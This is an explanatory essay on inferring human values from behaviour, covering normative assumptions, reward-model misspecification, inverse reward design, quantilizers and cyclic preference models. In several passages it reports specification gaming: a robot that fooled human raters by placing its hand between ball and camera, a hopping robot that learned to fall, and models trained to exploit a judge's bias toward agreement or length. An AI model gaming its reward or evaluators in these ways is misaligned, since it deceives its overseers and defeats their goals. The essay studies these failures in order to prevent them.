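A person who always chooses the highest reward behaves exactly like a person with the opposite values who always chooses the lowest. "Choose the lowest reward" is as short an instruction as "choose the highest reward", so simplicity gives almost no reason to attribute to someone their actual values rather than the exact opposite.

This doesn't limit prediction, since every pair predicts the same behavior, and it doesn't show that people have no values. But an analyst who wants to find those values needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a claim about what counts as wanting or as a mistake. Observation can't supply that claim. They compare this to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be.

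### Assumptions that break the tie

Defenders of fitting can accept all of this and reply that they need only modest assumptions. To rule out the mirror image, they need only assume that people tend to get more of what they want than of what they don't. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested such assumptions on simulated demonstrators walking around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards. Some demonstrators planned well, while others were shortsighted, overconfident or prone to temptation. A neural network had to learn both the planner and the rewards from 8,000 demonstrations, on the assumption that a demonstrator plans the same way on every grid.

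These are the results for the demonstrator that planned perfectly. The middle column gives the share of its actions that each version predicted correctly after the walls had moved, and the last column gives the true reward earned by a machine that planned with the inferred reward, as a share of the maximum:

| Extra assumption | Actions predicted | True reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 2.6% |
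| The demonstrator is close to optimal | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| The rewards are known for 7,000 of the grids | 62.0% | 86.9% |

The version that predicted best had inferred an almost worthless reward, as one would expect from Christiano's argument. Either assumption was enough to recover most of the value, with average earnings across all twelve demonstrators of 86.4% under one and 89.5% under the other. But flexibility reduced earnings for the perfect planner, for which an exact planning model earned 98.1%. The test was also favorable, because most of the demonstrators really were close to optimal and each had the same bias on every grid, whereas people probably have different biases in different tasks.

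Language models allow a test on agents that nobody built to fit the inference method's assumptions. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, instructed models to play 24 characters with different priorities about their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The models then played three games in which these priorities conflict. The researchers used the models' choices to infer both their priorities and several kinds of imperfection, such as looking only one step ahead or repeating the previous move. The inferred priorities broadly matched the instructions, with exceptions that varied by model and game, and a fit from one game helped predict play in the others. Preferences inferred from standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently predict play. The results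 are encouraging for those who defend inferring values from behavior, but an instruction to care about the environment is only a stand-in for a true value. If the inferred priority differs from the instruction, either the inference is wrong or the model never adopted the priority.

When the agent is a person, Armstrong himself proposes using the judgments people make about each other. In *Humans interpreting humans*, he observes that nearly everyone thinks that a person who turns red, shouts and throws a punch is angry and that drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans. He thinks people agree because evolution gave them similar mental mechanisms for understanding themselves and others. An analyst could therefore assume that one person's view of another's preferences and mistakes is informative.

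Armstrong (2019) rejects the further claim that this agreement reveals a fact the theorem overlooked. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he argues that to say someone has certain preferences is to interpret them, and that the interpretation feels simple and natural only because people are born with the machinery for it. An AI without that machinery could predict human behavior perfectly and still conclude that people are fully rational, and in his view it would not be wrong.

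Another way to break the tie is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with an excellent hand who calls a bet from a very confident opponent. She may want to win the money and be going by the odds. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence to mean that he holds the one hand that beats hers. She calls in both cases, but a program playing for the money would estimate its chances from the cards, while one playing to flatter would estimate them from the opponent's manner. Armstrong adds in *Normative assumptions need not be complex* that a short program could search an agent's code for a reward function and a planner that uses it, and so identify a reward much more complicated than the program doing the search. His simple version would find nothing in a human brain, because the brain isn't written that way.

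The replies refute the claim that nobody could ever infer values. They don't answer Christiano's point, because a good fit can't confirm the assumption used to choose among reward functions that fit equally well. Anyone who relies on shared human judgment also needs another guide where people disagree or have no judgment to share.

### How a good prediction can rest on a wrong motive

In practice, analysts do make assumptions, and some are false. Steinhardt and Evans (2017) collected examples of how false assumptions about an agent's circumstances lead to false conclusions about its values. For example, if an analyst wrongly believes that an agent could have done something, the agent will seem to have avoided it on purpose. Reflexes raise a related problem. If a pilot who is attacked in the cockpit hits back before thinking, software that labels events in a video has to classify the blow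 as either a choice or a mere movement, and only a choice would be evidence of what he values.

Mistakes about what a person knows are just as misleading. If someone walks to a cafe that has already closed, a program that assumes they knew it was closed infers that they wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, a program that assumes they remember them infers that they like resetting them.

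Even when an analyst knows exactly what an agent wants, uncertainty about its beliefs can make its choices unpredictable. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, knows how well each works for its current patients, and always maximizes good outcomes. Treatment A works for 40% of these patients and treatment B for 60%. Doctors then consider using the AI for people who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two models of the disease fit everything observed so far. Under one, A would help 20% of the new patients and B 80%, while under the other, A would help 80% and B 40%. Nobody can tell from the AI's record which model it has learned, so nobody can predict which treatment it will choose. In other cases the record does rule out some choices, especially if the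 new condition was already common among the old patients.

Motives are hardest to infer from behavior when people follow long-term plans. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes they enjoy boring tasks will be right 99% of the time. A model that includes the plan but gets some details wrong may do worse, so choosing the more accurate model could select the wrong motive. The error shows when a shortcut to the goal appears, because the first model predicts that the person will carry on with the boring task. Modeling people's goals correctly may not improve the finer predictions enough to make up the difference. Steinhardt and Evans cite a precedent from linguistics, where models that built in the tree structure of grammar predicted the next word less well than models that ignored it.

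In one simulation of procrastination, a woman has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last day. One program assumes she is rational apart from random errors. As she waits for six days, it wrongly comes to assign a very high probability to the paper not being worth the effort to her. When she finally writes it, the program attributes the whole sequence to randomness and returns to roughly its original estimate. A program that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring about the paper.

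A better list of biases solves that case, but Steinhardt and Evans don't think it would solve every case. Unlike the smoker described earlier, who wanted to quit, the smoker in their example would keep smoking even if a treatment could reliably cure his habit, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. They still think an AI assistant shouldn't offer him cigarettes at random moments. They base this on what people understand about addiction, which a model's predictive accuracy doesn't measure.

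### When measures that usually agree come apart

A good description of someone's values may be only one of several that agree in everyday life. *Why the tails come apart* explains the statistics behind this. The scatter plot of two strongly correlated measures is a narrow ellipse, and the point farthest to the right is usually not the highest. For example, the fastest baseball pitches out of the hand are not the fastest when they cross the plate.

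Suppose a million people take two tests whose scores follow normal distributions with a correlation of 0.9. The overlap between the best scorers shrinks as the selection gets stricter:

| Selected on the first test | Chance of also being in that group on the second |
|---|---|
| Top half | 86% |
| Top tenth | 69% |
| Top thousandth | 44% |
| Top millionth | 26% |

This kind of divergence is mild. A person chosen from the top millionth on the first test still scores about 4.5 standard deviations above average on the second, so anyone who wanted a high second score would be happy with the choice.

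Scott Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, extends the idea to concepts. Everyone agrees that a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. But when researchers ask people to rate their lives, Scandinavian countries come first; when they ask about positive emotions, Latin American countries do; and when they ask about meaning, African countries do. If a child learns the word "happy" from clear cases like the millionaire and the prisoner, those cases fit all three measures, so they don't determine which one she will apply to Finland and Costa Rica.

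Alexander thinks the divergence is greater in morality. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow moral rules all approve of giving to charity and condemn stealing from the poor. But if each could rearrange the universe, the results would horrify the others. He compares their moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track for many stops and then run to opposite ends of the map.

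A small change to the example of the tests produces the same divergence. Let the first measure be x, again normally distributed, and the second be x − 0.1x². Over the ordinary range their correlation is 0.99, higher than before. But the second measure peaks at x = 5 and then falls, so a machine that pushes x to 20 lowers it to −20. The correlation describes only the cases people have met and doesn't limit how far the measures diverge beyond them. That depends on the shape of the two measures in that range, which ordinary cases may not reveal.

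Alexander adds that the conflict exists within a single person. He feels drawn to several moral principles at once, and when they recommend different actions, he finds every option repugnant. In that case, there may be no answer for an analyst to discover, however good the method.

### Values that nobody has had occasion to show

Most outcomes never come up. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had a chance to demonstrate it. A machine's estimate of a person's values can be perfect for the values that the person is able to communicate, for example through their actions, and still be wrong about the rest. He calls this the value generalization problem, and it would remain even if the machine interpreted every action correctly.

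The problem gets worse as machines become more powerful. A program that picks the next song has to predict someone's taste in music, which it can learn to do from other listeners' data. A machine that could bring about unprecedented events would have to predict how people would judge those events, with no earlier data to learn from.

De Font-Reaulx proposes inferring values from other values. He is confident that a stranger wouldn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because people value their health. In his formula, the value of an outcome is its worth for its own sake plus the difference it makes to other things the person values. In an invented example, a woman rates having the flu at −100 and believes that a vaccination would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. Being vaccinated is then worth 6 to her, even if she has never had the chance to get a vaccine. An ordinary reward function would record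 the 6 but not the reason for it, so it would wrongly keep the value at 6 if the vaccine stopped working.

The method deals well with many unfamiliar disasters, since most of them would destroy things that people are known to care about. But it assumes that people's values follow roughly rationally from their goals and beliefs, which is another normative assumption. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a machine should do for someone who values smoking only because they falsely believe it is harmless. The method also can't settle the conflicts that trouble Alexander, because when a person's most basic values conflict, there is no deeper value to derive an answer from.

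## The case against relying on one objective

A reward function has to settle every conflict between a person's values, even where the person has no answer. Critics of the single objective think it is a mistake to let the function do this. The maximizer in the A-B-C example always chose A because of a small difference in fitted scores. A machine can avoid this kind of overcommitment by keeping many candidate rewards, optimizing less hard, or using a model that preserves the contradictions in the person's behavior. Some critics go further and deny that there is a correct reward to find.

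### Treating a stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward function with grass and dirt in mind, and it works well on both. Then the robot comes to lava, which Alice never thought about. The value her reward function gives lava is accidental, and a robot that takes it literally may drive straight in.

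A reward function that penalized lava would have produced the same behavior on grass and dirt. Alice's choice is therefore evidence about what she wants on those two surfaces and no evidence about lava. To formalize this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behavior in the environment they have in mind:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned in training by a robot that follows the stated reward)

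This applies the Boltzmann rule to the choice of a reward function instead of an action. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate true reward. Candidates that differ only in how they value lava fit Alice's choice equally well, so the robot keeps them all.

Keeping them all does not make the robot careful. Suppose that crossing the lava saves four steps, each costing 1, and that three equally likely candidates value the crossing at −20, 0 and +20. The average is 0, so a robot that maximizes the average reward crosses. In effect it has gone back to a single reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route whose worst score is highest:

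best route = the route that maximizes [ the lowest score that any candidate gives it ]

The worst score for crossing is −20 and the worst score for the detour is −4, so this robot goes around.

In their test, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the new maps were 5% lava. The harder versions gave the robot 50 raw measurements for each square instead of a lava detector. When the designer's reward was a weighted sum of those measurements, the cautious robot avoided the lava far more reliably than one that took the reward literally. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labeled every square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labeled lava as the target. In another version, two sensors agreed during training, but on the new maps lava registered as the target on one and as grass on the other. The cautious robot went to the square that both sensors identified as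 the target.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for rewards inferred from behavior. In a small grid with one tile of unknown value, a program that planned with the average reward rated crossing the tile at 8.0 and going around it at 5.2. Subtracting two standard deviations for uncertainty lowered the rating for crossing to 2.7, and the program went around.

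An obvious objection is that caution can keep a robot from acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. In the example above, the candidate that values the crossing at +20 has no influence on the decision, however probable it is. The method also needs at least one candidate close to the truth, because the worst case on a bad list may still be far too optimistic.

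Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask their designers follow-up questions, but it matters which questions they ask. In *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), a language model judged answers, with instructions to reward agreement with the user. Optimizing against this judge raised the trained model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. Correct labels could repair the judge, but answers drawn from the original model were mostly right, so they rarely exposed the flaw. After 58 distinct labels, the error rate was still 36.9%. Collecting all 116 possible labels took more than 14,000 draws from the original model, compared with 450 from a distribution designed to reach the answers the judge overvalued. A machine that asks only about typical cases may therefore learn very little about the cases that optimization will lead to.

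### Choosing from the top few percent

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting the optimizer instead of improving the reward. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her design, the quantilizer. The quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, for example one that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. It ranks the actions by fitted reward, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks from that fraction at random. At q = 1 it imitates the trusted distribution, and as q shrinks toward zero it approaches a maximizer limited to actions a person might take.

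The kept actions had a total probability of q under D, and they now have a total probability of 1. Each has therefore become 1/q times as likely, while the rest have dropped to zero. For every action a, the quantilizer's probability Q(a) satisfies

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm that an action does and that the fitted reward leaves out, where c(a) is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

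Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

So the expected harm is at most 1/q times what the trusted distribution would cause, or 100 times when q = 0.01.

Suppose that one in ten million trades by human traders sets off a crash costing $10 million, so the expected harm is $1 per trade. Suppose these trades also have the highest fitted reward, because they are very profitable for the trader. A maximizer always makes such a trade and does $10 million of harm each time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes one at most once in 100,000 trades, so its expected harm is at most $100 per trade. This limit holds even if nobody knows which trades are dangerous, as long as people rarely make them.

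Taylor also proved that no strategy with the same cap on probabilities earns more fitted reward. As *When to use quantilization* explains, this is because a capped strategy does best by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the cap allows.

The limit may reduce reward only slightly when the fitted reward is right. If the rewards of the trusted actions follow a normal distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 averages 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and one with q = 0.0001 averages 4.0. The second gains 1.3 standard deviations, but its harm bound is 100 times looser. Returns diminish in the same way for a machine that draws N samples and takes the best. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that in a similar setting no way of choosing among the samples can average more than √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean.

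*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) applies a related idea to language models. It replaces each answer's reward with its rank among the original model's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and adds a KL penalty of strength β. At β = 0.01, only answers in the top 5% become more likely, and at β = 0.001, only the top 1%. Because no rank exceeds 1, the ideal result of this training makes no answer more than about 1/β times as likely as before, so Taylor's bound applies here too, with β in place of q.

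The bound is relative to the trusted distribution, so if people's own actions do a lot of expected harm, 100 times as much may be a catastrophe. The protection also weakens over many decisions. If a disaster takes three unusual steps in a row, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses each step separately, the sequence can become 100³, or a million, times as likely. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly. Applying q to whole plans would restore the bound, but requires a trusted distribution over whole plans.

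*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proved that the guarantee also fails if the fitted reward can omit benefits of unlimited size, as well as harms. Suppose that 1% of a person's actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other 99% have a hidden cost of 10. On average, the person does slightly more good than harm. But a quantilizer that discards the beneficial 1% does harm every time, and larger hidden benefits could offset larger harms in the person's average.

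Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. One rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward when the real aim was to travel, and an ordinary optimizer learned to lean over and fall. Quantilizers did better than the optimizer on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task that met the conditions of Taylor's guarantee. The guarantee limits the damage but doesn't ensure that a quantilizer will outperform the people it learned from.

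### Keeping the cycle in the model

Inverse reward design and quantilizers both still score actions with ordinary reward functions, which cannot represent a cycle. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replaced the single score with a list of numbers for each option. In the smallest version, each option x has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the log-odds of choosing x over y are

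s(x, y) = x₁y₂ − x₂y₁

Swapping x and y reverses the sign, as it should, but the log-odds around a cycle need not add up to zero. Setting A = (1, 0), B = (0, 0.85) and C = (−1, −0.41) gives log-odds of 0.85 for A over B, 0.85 for B over C and 0.41 for C over A. These match the agent's 70%, 70% and 60%. On data that Zhang and colleagues built to contain cycles, their general preference model was almost always right, while a Bradley-Terry model did no better than guessing.

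With the numbers above, the more flexible model cannot represent a fourth option, D, that beats all three of the others. A + 0.48B + C = (0, 0), so s(D, A) + 0.48 s(D, B) + s(D, C) = 0 for any D, and the three scores cannot all be positive. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that longer lists do not fully solve the problem, because for any fixed length some cycle rules out an overall winner. To fix this, they add an ordinary score to the cyclic part, which improved accuracy on a standard test of reward models, in one case by 1.23%. A small gain is to be expected if the circular part of most real preferences is small, as it was in the Chatbot Arena votes.

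A model with cycles has no highest-scoring answer, so training needs another goal. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, look for the policy that does best against its strongest rival:

π* = the policy that maximizes [ the lowest probability, over all rival policies π′, that people prefer π's answer to π′'s ]

This is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each submit an answer and the preferred answer wins. In the A-B-C example, always choosing A is a poor strategy because a rival that always chooses C beats it 60% of the time. The equilibrium is to mix the three. In a three-way cycle like this one, each option's probability is proportional to the margin by which one of the other two beats the other. B beats C by 20 points over an even split, C beats A by 10, and A beats B by 20, so the probabilities are 40% for A, 20% for B and 40% for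 C. Against a rival that always chooses C, the mixture wins

0.4 × 40% + 0.2 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 50%

of the time, and the result is the same against A or B. So no rival wins more than half of its comparisons with the mixture.

Whether the mixture is better for the agent depends on what the agent wants. If it wants C, it now gets C 40% of the time instead of never. If it ranks A first and takes C by mistake, the mixture gives it something worse than A 60% of the time. Whichever option the mixture draws, the agent would usually swap it for one of the others.

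The argument for mixing is stronger when the percentages come from a group. Munos and colleagues describe a population of three types of people in nearly equal numbers. A tiny change in their shares makes a reward maximizer switch from always giving one answer to always giving another, while the equilibrium probabilities barely move. The mixture isn't proportional to people's first choices, though. In the A-B-C group, 30% of people rank B first, but B appears only 20% of the time.

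Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that the equilibrium mixes answers exactly when no answer beats every other by a majority. When one does, the equilibrium always gives that answer, even if 49% of people dislike it. They also proved that, for a randomly drawn group of at least three people, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. They assume that each person's ranking is partly random and that no answer is overwhelmingly better than the rest. So cycles should be common among many comparable answers, but the proof doesn't show that they matter much when some answers are plainly bad.

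Critics of this approach reply that the equilibrium still comes from optimizing against a learned model, which can be wrong. Munos and colleagues themselves add a KL penalty, partly because the preference model is likely to be more accurate near the policy that produced its data. When they tested the method on summarizing text, with another language model as the judge, the best version beat an ordinary reward-trained model in 59.8% of comparisons. Other versions lost to the reward-trained model, and Munos and colleagues warn that the test was not a fair comparison of the two approaches.

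Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, provide more direct evidence. They trained the same language model with two self-play methods, SPPO and GPO, using either a Bradley-Terry reward model or a general preference model. GPT-4-Turbo then compared the results with its own answers. The table shows the win rates before and after a correction for the judge's preference for long answers:

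| Method and size of preference model | Win rate, Bradley-Terry → general | Length-corrected win rate, Bradley-Terry → general | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2 billion parameters | 42.1% → 45.6% | 40.0% → 36.1% | +17% |
| SPPO, 8 billion | 40.9% → 41.6% | 42.6% → 39.5% | +22% |
| GPO, 2 billion | 44.2% → 48.3% | 42.2% → 37.7% | +20% |
| GPO, 8 billion | 38.6% → 41.5% | 40.4% → 39.0% | +65% |

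In all four cases the general preference model raised the plain win rate and lowered the corrected one, which suggests that training had mostly raised the win rate by making answers longer. Umer and colleagues achieved a much better corrected win rate of 56.5%, with shorter answers, by normalizing each dimension of the preference model separately and intervening when one began to dominate. Without that intervention, the corrected win rate was 8.65 points lower by the fifth round of training. They note that their method cannot recover an aspect of quality that the preference model fails to represent. Allowing for cycles removes one source of error, but training can still exploit the others.

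### Doing without true values

All these methods leave open what the machine should do when its models of a person disagree. Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI safety, thinks the answer changes if people have no single true set of values. In *Goodhart*, the final post of his series "Reducing Goodhart", he argues that they don't. A person is a physical system, and even complete knowledge of someone's brain would leave room for several reasonable accounts of what they want. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once someone optimizes it. In his view, when optimization goes wrong, accounts that agree in everyday life conflict with each other, whereas the usual explanation is that a proxy drifts away from what a person truly values.

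Suppose that four accounts of a woman's values agree about her ordinary weekends, but three rate a drug that would keep her in permanent bliss at −5 and the fourth rates it at 1,000. If one account were true and each was equally likely to be, the standard approach would be to average them, giving the drug a score of about 246. Steiner would have the machine avoid the drug because the accounts disagree so much. He thinks there is "no indescribable heavenworld hiding out in the weird states of the universe", only situations in which the idea of human preferences breaks down. His view provides a reason for the caution in inverse reward design that uncertainty about a single true reward does not.

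Steiner also wants machines to learn how people would like to be interpreted, including which of their preferences they endorse and how to resolve conflicts. He accepts that this is circular, since a machine must already interpret people to learn how they want to be interpreted. By this standard he finds most existing proposals incomplete. Methods that limit side effects keep the world familiar, but they offer only a few settings for expressing how a person wants to be interpreted. Close human supervision can cover many values but fails when people misread what the machine is doing. In one earlier experiment, people rewarded a robot for grasping a ball when it had only put its hand between the ball and the camera.

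A commenter on Steiner's post objected that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, particularly if AI systems are to invent new technologies. Advice to stay where the accounts agree doesn't help then, and the machine still needs a rule for choosing. Steiner lists turning inferred values into plans as one of his unsolved problems. One possible rule is to pick the plan whose lowest rating is highest, but then the machine is again maximizing a single number. A powerful optimizer would look for plans that all the accounts wrongly rate highly.

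Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target even for a machine that serves one person, partly because some values have no common scale. Suppose someone cannot decide between a career in music and one in law, and would still be undecided if law paid slightly more. If the two careers had equal scores, the raise would make law preferable. Giving each career a range of scores describes the person better. One career is then preferable only if its whole range lies above the other's. If music scores 40 to 80 and law 50 to 70, neither is preferable, and a raise that moves law to 51 to 71 does not change that.

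Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that people form preferences from reasons, and that these preferences change over time and with context. They argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to maximize expected utility. Developers could build tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent within a task but don't add up to one utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would therefore use reward learning only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. This would still allow the uses for which defenders have the strongest evidence, such as predicting taxi routes. For a general-purpose assistant, they propose a standard for what makes a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on.

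That standard still has to guide particular decisions. An assistant that cannot rank two careers can describe both and leave the choice to the user, but a self-driving car cannot leave every hard choice to its passengers. If developers train an assistant on people's judgments of how well its answers meet the standard, they are fitting a reward again, though to a narrower question than what people want overall. If the people negotiating the standard vote on three drafts two at a time, their votes can also form a cycle like the one among A, B and C. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favor agreement over adding up votes, but this avoids the cycle only if the parties can agree.

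## How much does a wrong model of the agent matter?

Anyone who fits a reward, even for a narrow task like driving, needs a behavioral model, and nobody expects to have a perfect one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) asks whether a mostly accurate model is enough to infer a mostly accurate reward. If it is, researchers can deal with misspecification by gradually improving their models. If a slight error in the model can ruin the reward, misspecification may be impossible to overcome in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't settle this, because it concerns an analyst who knows nothing about how the person plans, whereas here the analyst knows almost everything.

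### When two rewards count as close

Comparing two reward functions number by number is misleading, because rewards that look very different can recommend the same behavior. Doubling every reward changes no decision. Neither does potential shaping, which assigns any number Φ(s) to each state and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This change is harmless because the agent gains γΦ on entering a state and loses Φ on leaving it one step later. Discounted by γ, the loss cancels the gain. A third harmless change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of these three changes turns one into the other.

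A distance measure called STARC ignores all three. For each reward function, it finds the smallest version that shaping and redistribution can produce and scales it to length 1. Calling the result s(R), the distance is

d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

Suppose a person chooses among three meals worth 2, 1 and 0 to her. Rewards of 14, 12 and 10 are at distance 0 from these, since they rank every policy identically, and rewards of 0, 1 and 2 are at distance 1, the maximum. A reward that ranks all policies equally is at distance 0.5 from any reward that doesn't. The loss from optimizing the wrong reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance.

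### How a small error can ruin the reward

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate used this distance to test the standard behavioral models. They call a model robust if the fitted reward stays within a chosen distance of the true reward, whatever the true reward is.

Their first result is that no continuous behavioral model is robust to small changes in the observed policy. A model is continuous if a small change in the reward makes only a small change in behavior, as is true of the Boltzmann rule. Suppose tea is worth 100.01 to someone and coffee 100. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, she picks tea 50.25% of the time. If the values were swapped, she would pick it 49.75% of the time. An observation that is off by half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred reward, which is an error of 1 on the STARC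 scale. Ruling out very small rewards doesn't help, because the 100 that both drinks share has no effect on her choice.

This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the example only works for a person whose behavior hardly depends on her reward. If she barely cares which drink she gets, the wrong one does her almost no harm. But a beginner may also choose almost at random when the choice matters a lot, and then the analyst could badly misjudge what the beginner wants.

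The result about discounting is more troubling, because it also applies to agents with clear preferences. Suppose an agent can go straight to an exit, which is worth 1, or pass through a side room first, which is worth nothing. Its discount factor is 0.90, but the analyst believes it is 0.89. The analyst can then explain the agent's behavior with a reward that contains a hidden loan:

| | Going straight | Entering the side room | Leaving the side room | Value of the detour at γ = 0.89 | Value of the detour at γ = 0.90 |
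|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fitted reward | 1 | −178 | 200 | 0 | 2 |

At the analyst's discount factor, both rewards make going straight better by 1. With β = 1, the agent goes straight 73% of the time under either reward, so the fit is perfect. But at the agent's real discount factor, the fitted reward makes the detour better by 1, and a machine that planned for the agent with that reward would choose the detour. The STARC distance between the two rewards is again 1.

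Reducing the error in the discount factor doesn't remove the problem, because a large enough loan still reverses the choice. The repayment must exceed 100 if the error is 0.01, and 1,000 if it is 0.001. Skalse and Abate proved that in any environment where actions matter at all, any error in the discount factor can put the fitted reward at least 0.5 from the true one. They describe 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, which overstates it somewhat, since orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart by their formula. But 0.5 is still as far from the true reward as a reward that makes every choice equally good.

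They proved the same for errors about the dynamics, meaning the probability of each outcome given an action. In one of their examples, an agent walks on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each a third of the time. Suppose it dislikes moving straight right (−1) and likes both diagonals (2 each). Trying to go right then earns 1 on average, so the agent tries to go right. An analyst who thinks the grid isn't slippery concludes that the agent likes moving straight right. On a grid that isn't slippery, a machine acting on this conclusion would keep choosing the move that the agent dislikes.

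Getting the noise parameter β wrong does not cause this problem. An agent with β = 2 behaves exactly like one with β = 1 and rewards twice as large, so an analyst who has β wrong will infer rewards that are all too large or too small by the same factor. These rewards still rank every policy correctly.

### Conditions that keep small errors small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had reached a more hopeful conclusion, though they also proved a negative result. Whenever actions are continuous, any set of observations could badly mislead an analyst whose model omits some small bias in the person's behavior. Suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1. She prefers low numbers but is irrationally drawn to a tiny interval next to 1. A model without this quirk describes her almost perfectly, but if the analyst's only observation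 falls in that interval, the analyst will conclude that she likes high numbers. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to be at exactly the actions that the analyst happened to record.

Their good news is a bound. If θ* stands for the true reward parameters, θ̂ for the inferred ones, π* for the person's real policy and π̂ for the assumed one, then

average of ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL(π* ‖ π̂)

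The right-hand side averages over the situations the person actually gets into. Because the left-hand side is squared, reducing the model's divergence by a factor of 100 reduces the limit on the typical error by a factor of 10.

The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it requires that every change in the reward parameters shows up in behavior, and that once an action becomes less attractive as a parameter rises, it doesn't become attractive again as the parameter rises further. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. The assumption can fail even in simple cases, such as a small grid described by Hong and colleagues, where going up is the best move when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

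They also bounded the effect of a wrong discount factor on behavior. The limit on the divergence is

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̂ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̂)(1 − γ*))

where γ* is the person's discount factor and γ̂ the assumed one. It shrinks to zero with the error, as one would hope, but it can be very loose. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, it comes to 3.6 nats. A model could satisfy that while giving a probability of about 1 in 6,000 to something the person does half the time.

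The two sets of theorems are compatible because Hong and colleagues' assumptions rule out the hidden loan. They assume strong log-concavity, which requires every change in the reward to change predicted behavior, and a loan at the assumed interest rate does not change it. They also assume that the data single out one reward. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, which they made to keep ambiguity separate from misspecification. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real problems, and that nobody has examined how often log-concavity holds.

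In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, only one number in the reward was unknown. In three small grids, that number was the value of a goal beyond some lava, and the simulated demonstrators either underestimated how often they would slip or were shortsighted. In the video game Lunar Lander, it was the position of the landing pad, and the demonstrators either misjudged their engines or had not finished learning to fly. In every case, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the error in the model of the demonstrator.

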